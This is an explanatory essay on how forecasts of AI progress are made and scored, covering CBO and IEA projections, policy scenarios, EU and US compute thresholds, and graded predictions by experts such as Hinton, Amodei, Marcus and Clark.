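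CBO projects the budget under current law and does not claim to predict what Congress will do, so its projection will miss if Congress taxes AI companies heavily in 2029. In their mildest scenario, Dynan and colleagues estimate that faster growth from AI would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years. About 30 of those points arise because existing rules and CBO's methods let spending grow more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would allow this, because Congress has historically kept much of its spending roughly in line with GDP.

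### A projection for data centres, one year on

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has made a projection that depends much more directly on AI. In April 2025 it estimated that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity.

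Growth from 415 TWh to 945 TWh in six years averages 14.7% a year. At that rate, data centres would have used 476 TWh in 2025. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the actual figure at 485 TWh, 17% more than the year before. The steady-growth estimate was therefore 9 TWh too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been 70 TWh too low.

That is a good start, but one year out of six is a weak test, because most data centres that opened in 2025 were already under construction when the IEA made its projection. The IEA also produces the estimate of what happened, as well as the projection. It has asked technology companies to disclose more about their energy use, which suggests its figures for past years are uncertain too.

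The IEA's new projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, almost unchanged even though the largest technology companies have since greatly raised their spending plans. The IEA argues that shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment have made the fastest near-term growth less likely. Its projection implies a marked slowdown. Electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. At 50% a year, it would grow more than sevenfold.

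AI's abilities are hard to infer from these figures, because the 2030 projection could prove right whether AI stalls or transforms the economy. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If electricity use grows by 15% in a year while the energy per task falls tenfold, data centres can do 11.5 times as many of the same tasks. But people also switch to heavier uses such as video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request.

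The IEA adds three alternative cases, called Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, but does not give their probabilities in the published descriptions. If consumption in 2030 is far from 950 TWh, readers will be able to measure the error but not tell whether the IEA had thought an error that large was unlikely.

### Scenarios that leave almost nothing out

The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, perhaps because data or energy run short. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

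The outlook draws on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which describes four scenarios and calls them all plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Almost any outcome in 2030 would fit one of these scenarios, with the main exception being that AI systems have got worse.

Such a range can't be scored, because "plausible" doesn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 97% chance. Suppose two experts, Priya and Lars, both sign a statement that four outcomes are plausible. Priya privately gives acceleration a 97% chance and the other three 1% each, while Lars gives stalling 97% and the others 1% each. If AI progress accelerates, Priya's log score is −0.03 and Lars's is −4.61, but the statement they signed has no score. A reader could assume that each outcome has a 25% chance, which would score −1.39 whatever happened, but that forecast would be the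 reader's own.

The UK's Government Office for Science took a more detailed approach in 2023 with five scenarios for 2030:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI: highly capable but unpredictable open models become widely available.
- AI Disrupts the Workforce: capable but narrow systems replace workers and provoke a public backlash.
- AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems circulate, and criminals and others misuse them.
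- Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: very capable general systems spread through the economy, and people struggle to tell whether they are safe.
- AI Disappoints: progress is modest, businesses find AI hard to use, and investors lose interest.

These scenarios differ in what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how people use it and how well countries cooperate. That makes them more vivid but harder to grade, since the real 2030 may combine the technology of one scenario with the politics of another. "AI Disappoints" already looks doubtful on capability because agents can finish some week-long tasks. But the government gave it no probability, so its failure would not be evidence for or against the government's judgement.

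### How scenarios can still help a planner

Planners don't always need a probability. Suppose a labour ministry is choosing between doing nothing about AI, starting a large retraining programme now, and starting a small one that it can expand quickly. The table gives invented total costs in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers who lose their jobs.

| Choice | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
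|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Large programme now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Small programme that can expand | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |

In every scenario, the small programme is at most £1 billion worse than the best choice. Doing nothing can be £12 billion worse, and the large programme £5 billion worse. A ministry that wants to avoid a serious mistake can pick the small programme without deciding which future is most likely. Dynan and colleagues, who refused to put probabilities on their four scenarios, likewise recommend policies that would work reasonably well in several of them.

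Ministers still need some estimate of probability. If the only possibilities were stalling and accelerating, the small programme would be better than doing nothing only if the chance of acceleration exceeded one in twelve, or about 8%. A minister who thinks the chance is 1% should save the money, however plausible the scenario sounds.

Scenarios would be more useful as forecasts if each came with criteria for recognising it. The OECD is developing indicators of AI capability, and the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that its scenarios use them. If the OECD decided in advance which indicator levels in 2030 would count as "stalling" or "accelerating", it could ask the same experts for probabilities and score their answers five years later.

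### Compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act includes a threshold that depends on a prediction about AI, although the Act doesn't state that prediction. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. A company whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

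When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and required companies to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so no known model was above the American threshold.

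Counts and forecasts made since then show how quickly the meaning of a fixed threshold changes. The forecasts come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which gives ranges that should contain the true number 90% of the time.

| Threshold | Known models above it when drafted | Later count | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ (EU) | GPT-4 and probably Gemini | Over 30 by June 2025, according to Epoch AI | 103 to 306 |
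| $10^{26}$ (US, revoked) | None | Probably first passed by Grok 3 in February 2025 | 45 to 148 |

The European drafters didn't publish a forecast of how many models would qualify, so it's unclear whether they expected too little growth. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, so they may have expected the number to climb and planned to raise the threshold later. Or they may have wanted to cover dozens of models.

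The American threshold is easier to interpret. The reporting rule applied to nobody when it was written, so its drafters presumably expected that somebody might cross the threshold later. They could have roughly estimated when. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, used a fifth of the threshold amount, which suggested a first crossing in about spring 2024. Grok 3 crossed the threshold nearly a year later than that, about four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. But the order gave no date and described the threshold as a stopgap until officials defined a better one, so even here the forecast is the observer's reconstruction.

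The number of training operations also measures effort, not ability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match GPT-4 two years later with about $2.2\times10^{24}$ operations, well below the European threshold. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This rule needs no forecast of computing power, but models that once counted as dangerous would no longer be covered as bigger ones appeared.

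### Why a precaution doesn't reveal a probability

People often treat a safety rule as proof that its supporters expect disaster. The most that a rule can usually show is a minimum. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ that has probability $p$ of happening. The measure saves $pL$ on average, so it is worth having if

$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, a sensible government adopts it when it thinks the probability of that loss is above 1%. It would pass the same law whether it believed the probability was 2% or 90%.

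When a possible loss is very large, even a tiny probability of it can justify a policy. If a reporting rule costs $100 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the rule pays for itself if the catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Passing the rule is therefore almost no evidence of how likely anyone thinks the catastrophe is.

But few rules prevent the whole loss. If a measure removes only a share $e$ of the risk, the condition becomes $p>C/(eL)$. With the same cost of 1 and loss of 100, a measure that stops one disaster in ten is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 10%. An outsider therefore can't infer $p$ without knowing how effective the drafters thought the rule would be, and drafters seldom quantify that.

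Measures that a government rejects can supply a maximum probability. If it also rejected a ban that would cost 20 and prevent the entire loss, it may have thought the probability was below 20%. Together the two decisions suggest a range of 1% to 20%. But it may have rejected the ban because the courts would have struck it down or other countries wouldn't have joined.

The same problem affects repeals. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support a rule that costs 1% of the possible loss and oppose one that costs 10%. So even if President Trump and his predecessor saw the same danger, Trump could have revoked the order because he thought regulation was more expensive.

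### How negotiation, delay and caution change the wording

People with different views usually have to agree on an official text. In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiators settled the AI Act's threshold, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models. A threshold decides which companies bear the cost of complying, so industrial policy may have influenced the number as much as anyone's view of the risk did.

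Governments didn't negotiate the text of the *International AI Safety Report* in this way, because the experts had full discretion over its content, but the experts still had to agree with one another. If they were as divided as the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a range from plateau to acceleration may be the only outlook they could all accept. The report would give the same range if every expert were deeply unsure, and a policymaker would want to know whether it reflects disagreement or uncertainty.

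Other bodies then repeat the agreed wording. The OECD's scenarios fed into the safety report, and *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, repeats the same range. The three official documents therefore count as one assessment.

Official forecasts are already dated when they are published. CBO's February outlook reflects economic developments up to 3 December 2025, and Congress may rely on it until the next one. The safety report, as summarised by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, states that the complexity of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every seven months. That was METR's long-run average, and growth had already sped up. From February 2026 to the end of 2030, a seven-month doubling time would make the tasks agents can complete about 345 times longer, while a four-month doubling time would make them nearly 28,000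 times longer.

Officials may also prefer forecasts that won't embarrass them. If CBO assumed that AI would add a full percentage point to growth and it didn't, critics would accuse the agency of hiding the true deficit. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", though he doubted that anybody could know the right figure. He may be bolder because he no longer has to defend an official forecast, but he also spoke after months of further AI progress, so his higher estimate isn't clear evidence that CBO was being cautious.

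Political incentives can have the opposite effect. AEI contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8% growth a year with the Trump administration's 3.0%. Over ten years, the administration's rate would make the economy about 12% larger than CBO's would. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reports that the administration has used the expected productivity gains from AI to argue for lower interest rates. Both growth forecasts will be easy to check, but either could be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration, tariffs or tax cuts.

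## Interviews and public statements by experts

An expert in an interview answers in seconds, while officials may spend months agreeing on the wording of a forecast. Interview forecasts come without a rule for deciding whether they came true, so whoever scores them has to supply one afterwards, usually when the outcome is already known. They look easier to check than policy scenarios because experts often name a date and sometimes a probability.

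### Turning a remark into a forecast

Recording the same details for every remark before looking at the outcome helps protect against hindsight bias. The table lists these details for a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, using the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I think we'll be there in three to six months", with "there" meaning a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" |
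| Date | 10 March 2025 |
| Event | AI writes 90% of "the code" (he didn't specify whose) |
| Deadline | 10 June to 10 September 2025 |
| Stated confidence | "I think" |
| Source for the outcome | None |

A second person should fill in the same table without seeing the first person's answers, because the two may well disagree. For example, readers have disagreed about the deadline for a prediction about radiologists that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2016. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, gives the deadline as 2021. A reader in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* set it at November 2026, because Hinton had added that it might take ten years.

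With a large set of remarks, the coders can measure how well they agree. Suppose each of them marks 70% of the predictions as wrong, and their verdicts match 80% of the time. Two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would match 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.52$$

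That is only moderate agreement, so a hit rate calculated from these verdicts would depend a good deal on who did the coding.

Stated confidence is the hardest entry to fill in, because people attach very different probabilities to the same words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

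Some speakers make clear what they mean by "likely" by adding a number. Clark (2026) wrote of a "likely chance (60%+)" in *Import AI 455*, and a poster named Aidan McLau called it "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize maths problem in 2025. None did, so McLau's Brier score is 0.36. If he had left out the number, someone scoring the forecast who read "likely" as 90% would have given him a worse score of 0.81.

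Anyone recording these forecasts also has to keep each number with the claim it refers to. In the same interview, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, but that figure referred to AI matching Nobel Prize winners within two to four years, not to his prediction about code.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*Forecasting AI Progress* notes that by 2018 AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The best-known study of such predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used 257 that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

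Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037, and if a predictor gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which in a prediction from 1990 could mean 2020 or the midpoint, 2005. Because he was the only coder, nobody knows how often a second coder would have chosen a different year.

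Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The dates also seemed to cluster 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 not attributed to experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than lay people at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

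That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on something such as a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala have accepted the correction, and Armstrong has produced a new breakdown by profession.

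| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though the data are sparse. People probably choose to work on AGI partly because they think it is achievable soon, so their earlier predicted dates may reflect this selection effect as much as what they learn in the field.

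If people always predict AI in about twenty years, their date moves one year later every year and is no evidence of when AI will arrive. But finding 36% of predictions in a 15-year window shows only mild clustering, since dates spread evenly over the next 45 years would put a third of them there. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 failed predictions had clustered at a similar distance, but that comparison is weak because a prediction made in 1980 could only have failed by 2012 if it named a date less than 32 years ahead.

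One study found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

One argument for distrusting experts' predictions of human-level AI was that people develop good judgement when they get quick, repeated feedback, and no one had ever seen such a prediction come true. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that predicted dates spread over a century can't all be right, although the predictions could still be informative as a whole.

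### Predictions that have come due

Hinton made his radiology prediction at a 2016 conference on machine learning, according to Data Skeptic. "People should stop training radiologists now", he said. He said it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", though "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that none of the other speakers on stage objected.

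Gans separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the average radiologist's 2025 salary at $571,000.

High salaries don't show whether software reads scans better than people, so Hinton's prediction has to be checked against other evidence. Most of the software looks for one condition in one type of image, and a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover a normal day's work. Hinton now calls his prediction a bad one. In AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he says he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not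 the direction. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said he was off by about a factor of three, which would change five years to fifteen and move the date to about 2031.

Amodei's prediction about code is harder to judge because the result depends on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the prediction about seven months after he made it, using public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the industry as a whole. Claude gave the prediction an F and used industry surveys to estimate how much code AI was writing.

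| What counts as "the code" | AI's estimated share in autumn 2025 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | Wrong |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Right |
| All code in the industry | About 40% | Wrong |
| Code in use across the industry | 20% to 25% | Wrong |

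A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but Google's and Microsoft's own figures were also far below 90%. AI Productivity reports that AI generated about 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and roughly 30% of Microsoft's in mid-2025.

Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to mean a median of four and a half months and about a 65% chance within six. That gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of −1.05, whether his forecast is read as company-wide or industry-wide. He was much further off about the industry, but scores for yes-or-no forecasts don't depend on the size of the miss. If he had given a range for the share of code, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) could have reflected the difference.

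He never clearly withdrew the prediction. In October 2025 he called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams" when the interviewer pressed him. Many news stories left out that qualification.

Amodei also said in March 2025 that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, which is too vague to score. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but he didn't explain how he measured this. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction on its anniversary. It began skeptically but concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too glib.

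Even a correct figure for the share of code that AI writes would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a company. METR (2026) raises the possibility that much AI-written code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Suppose programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine lines for each of theirs. AI then writes 90% of the code, but the total value of the code is only 1.45 to 2.8 times what it was.

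Sceptics make failed predictions too. In 2023, Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions each year, considered a puzzle that asks for a 20-word sequence with exactly two double repetitions and two triple repetitions of a word. She thought a model might solve it by 2025, but that "probably something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved". In *2025 in AI predictions* she marks this prediction as false and says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. This was a strict grade, since she could have kept looking for another "nearby" puzzle that models fail.

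In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more precise sceptical forecast. He said that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list connected with his bet against the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judged the forecast correct. The next table gives a score for one prediction from each person.

| Prediction | Probability | Came true? | Brier score | Log score |
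|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI beats radiologists within five years | 80% (guess) | No | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| Taylor: an easy puzzle nearby stays unsolved | 70% (guess) | No | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | 65% (Redwood Research's reading) | No | 0.42 | −1.05 |
| McLau: an o-series model solves a prize problem | 60% (stated) | No | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four tasks | 95% (guess) | Yes | 0.00 | −0.05 |

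Only McLau's probability is his own. If "completely obvious" meant 95% to Hinton, his Brier score would be 0.90.

### Current predictions and what they refer to

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI, made forecasts about different things, though they are often cited as holding opposite views on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Clark's 60% estimate is for AI research with no human involvement, by a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports his figure for 2027. Karpathy was forecasting AGI, and he described his date as a rough average, saying "it just feels like a decade to me". His remark and most of the others here come from Taylor's list.

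| Speaker | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark (May 2026) | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Andrew Critch (2025) | AI that can replace people more cheaply in most jobs, weighted by power | 75% by the end of 2028 |
| Dario Amodei (March 2025) | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields and does any remote work | 70–80% within two to four years |
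| Ege Erdil (2025) | Full automation of remote work | About 30% within ten years |
| Andrej Karpathy (2025) | AGI | About a decade |
| Ilya Sutskever (2025) | AI that learns as well as a person | Five to twenty years |
| Andrew Ng (2025) | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | Decades or longer |

Clark and Karpathy could both be right if AI learns to improve language models in 2028 but takes until 2035 to master everything else. Most people who expect the first in 2028 would expect the rest before 2035, so the two probably disagree, but by less than the seven-year gap between their dates suggests.

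Clark gives a 30% chance that an AI system that "could plausibly" build its successor will exist by 2027, and "60%+" by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, these figures put about 30% on 2028 alone. If 2027 ends without such a system, he should raise his estimate for 2028 to about 43%, because 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in that year. His forecast will still be hard to score, because "60%+" is a minimum and people could argue for years about whether a system "could plausibly" build its successor if no company lets it try.

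### Who gets quoted and who gets remembered

Of the twelve graded predictions about 2025 in Taylor's list, ten were wrong or mostly wrong, and nine of those ten overestimated AI. Taylor suggests this is because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive soon. By contrast, the XPT's participants and the Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks.

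The same thing seems to have happened in the 1970s. The few well-known public predictions from before 1980 were for dates that have since passed. But a survey by the British researcher Donald Michie, which covered about ten times as many people, suggests that most computer scientists at the time didn't expect human-level AI before 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's data appear to count that survey as one prediction.

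People also remember predictions selectively. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* collects 13 remarks for entertainment, and the archive that lists Hinton's prediction includes only failures. Successful predictions can mislead too. If 200 experts each make a different prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten of them will be right. Those ten are likely to be asked what will happen next, although they forecast no better than the other 190.

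Speakers also have something to gain. Redwood Research points out that Amodei has an incentive to suggest both that AI is advancing quickly and that his predictions came true. Clark works for the same company. Sceptics have books and reputations to defend. Gans checked whether his book had repeated Hinton's advice, found that it hadn't, and wrote, "Now I can gloat". An author whose book had agreed with Hinton would have had less reason to mention it.

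Few people judge their own forecasts strictly. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a forecast that is off by one year is wrong about task length by a factor of 8, and one that is off by two years is wrong by a factor of 64.

### Asking experts in a structured way

In a structured elicitation, researchers ask every expert the same defined question and record all the answers, including the unremarkable ones. A well-established example is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers, usually over two or more rounds. Nobody on stage challenged Hinton, but anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous colleague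 without embarrassment.

METR (2025) ran a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that shows how much work it takes to write a clear question. To ask whether AI could make AI progress three times as fast, the organisers wrote a question about effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. For example, a model that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Participants gave the probability that, within some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

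The eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and the ten superforecasters gave 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which closed most of the gap.

These pairs of numbers also contain information about what people already expected. For any one person,

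$$P(A)=P(C)\,P(A\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(A\mid\text{not }C)$$

where $A$ is the acceleration and $C$ is success on the month-long projects. Someone who moves from 8% to 18% on learning $C$ can't have given $C$ more than a 44% chance, because $8/18\approx0.44$. Someone who moves only from 20% to 20.5% either expected $C$ already or thinks it hardly matters. Medians don't follow the formula exactly, but the calculation suggests why the same news would move the superforecasters more.

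The pilot didn't settle the larger disagreement. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a tenfold acceleration. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were split. So the two groups were partly imagining different futures, despite the careful definition.

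With eight and ten participants, one or two people changing their minds could noticeably move a median. Answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR describes the results as suggestive only. The experts were chosen for experience in forecasting AI or in technical research, so they don't represent the wider field.

### Reasons, mechanisms and changes of mind

A long interview can show why a forecast failed, which a Brier score can't. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton explains that he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also supervise imaging, advise other doctors and teach. According to Gans, diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time.

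Hinton also overlooked that demand for scans could rise as they become cheaper. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans and hospitals then order twice as many, the number of radiologists stays the same. He expects call centres to need fewer staff, because people won't complain about their bills much more often just because calls are cheaper to answer. The interviewer replied that AI now handles the simple calls, leaving staff to spend longer on the difficult ones. Measuring how many calls customers make and how long staff spend on each, as AI takes over the routine ones, could help resolve the disagreement.

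An expert's reasons also help a reader judge how uncertain a predicted date is. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of money and effort, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well by extending a trend, but new insights are very hard to forecast. If two experts both say 2035, the date may therefore be less uncertain when it comes from extending a trend in computing power than when it depends on an unknown idea.

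Experts sometimes explain what changed their minds, as Ajeya Cotra did when new models overtook her written forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and a rival coding model were well above its author's expectations. He treated that as weak evidence, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but revised his views more when Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again soon afterwards. Interviewers could ask experts in advance what would change their minds, for instance how many surprisingly capable models in a row would make Karpathy abandon his forecast of a decade, or how many disappointing ones would make Clark lower his 60% estimate.
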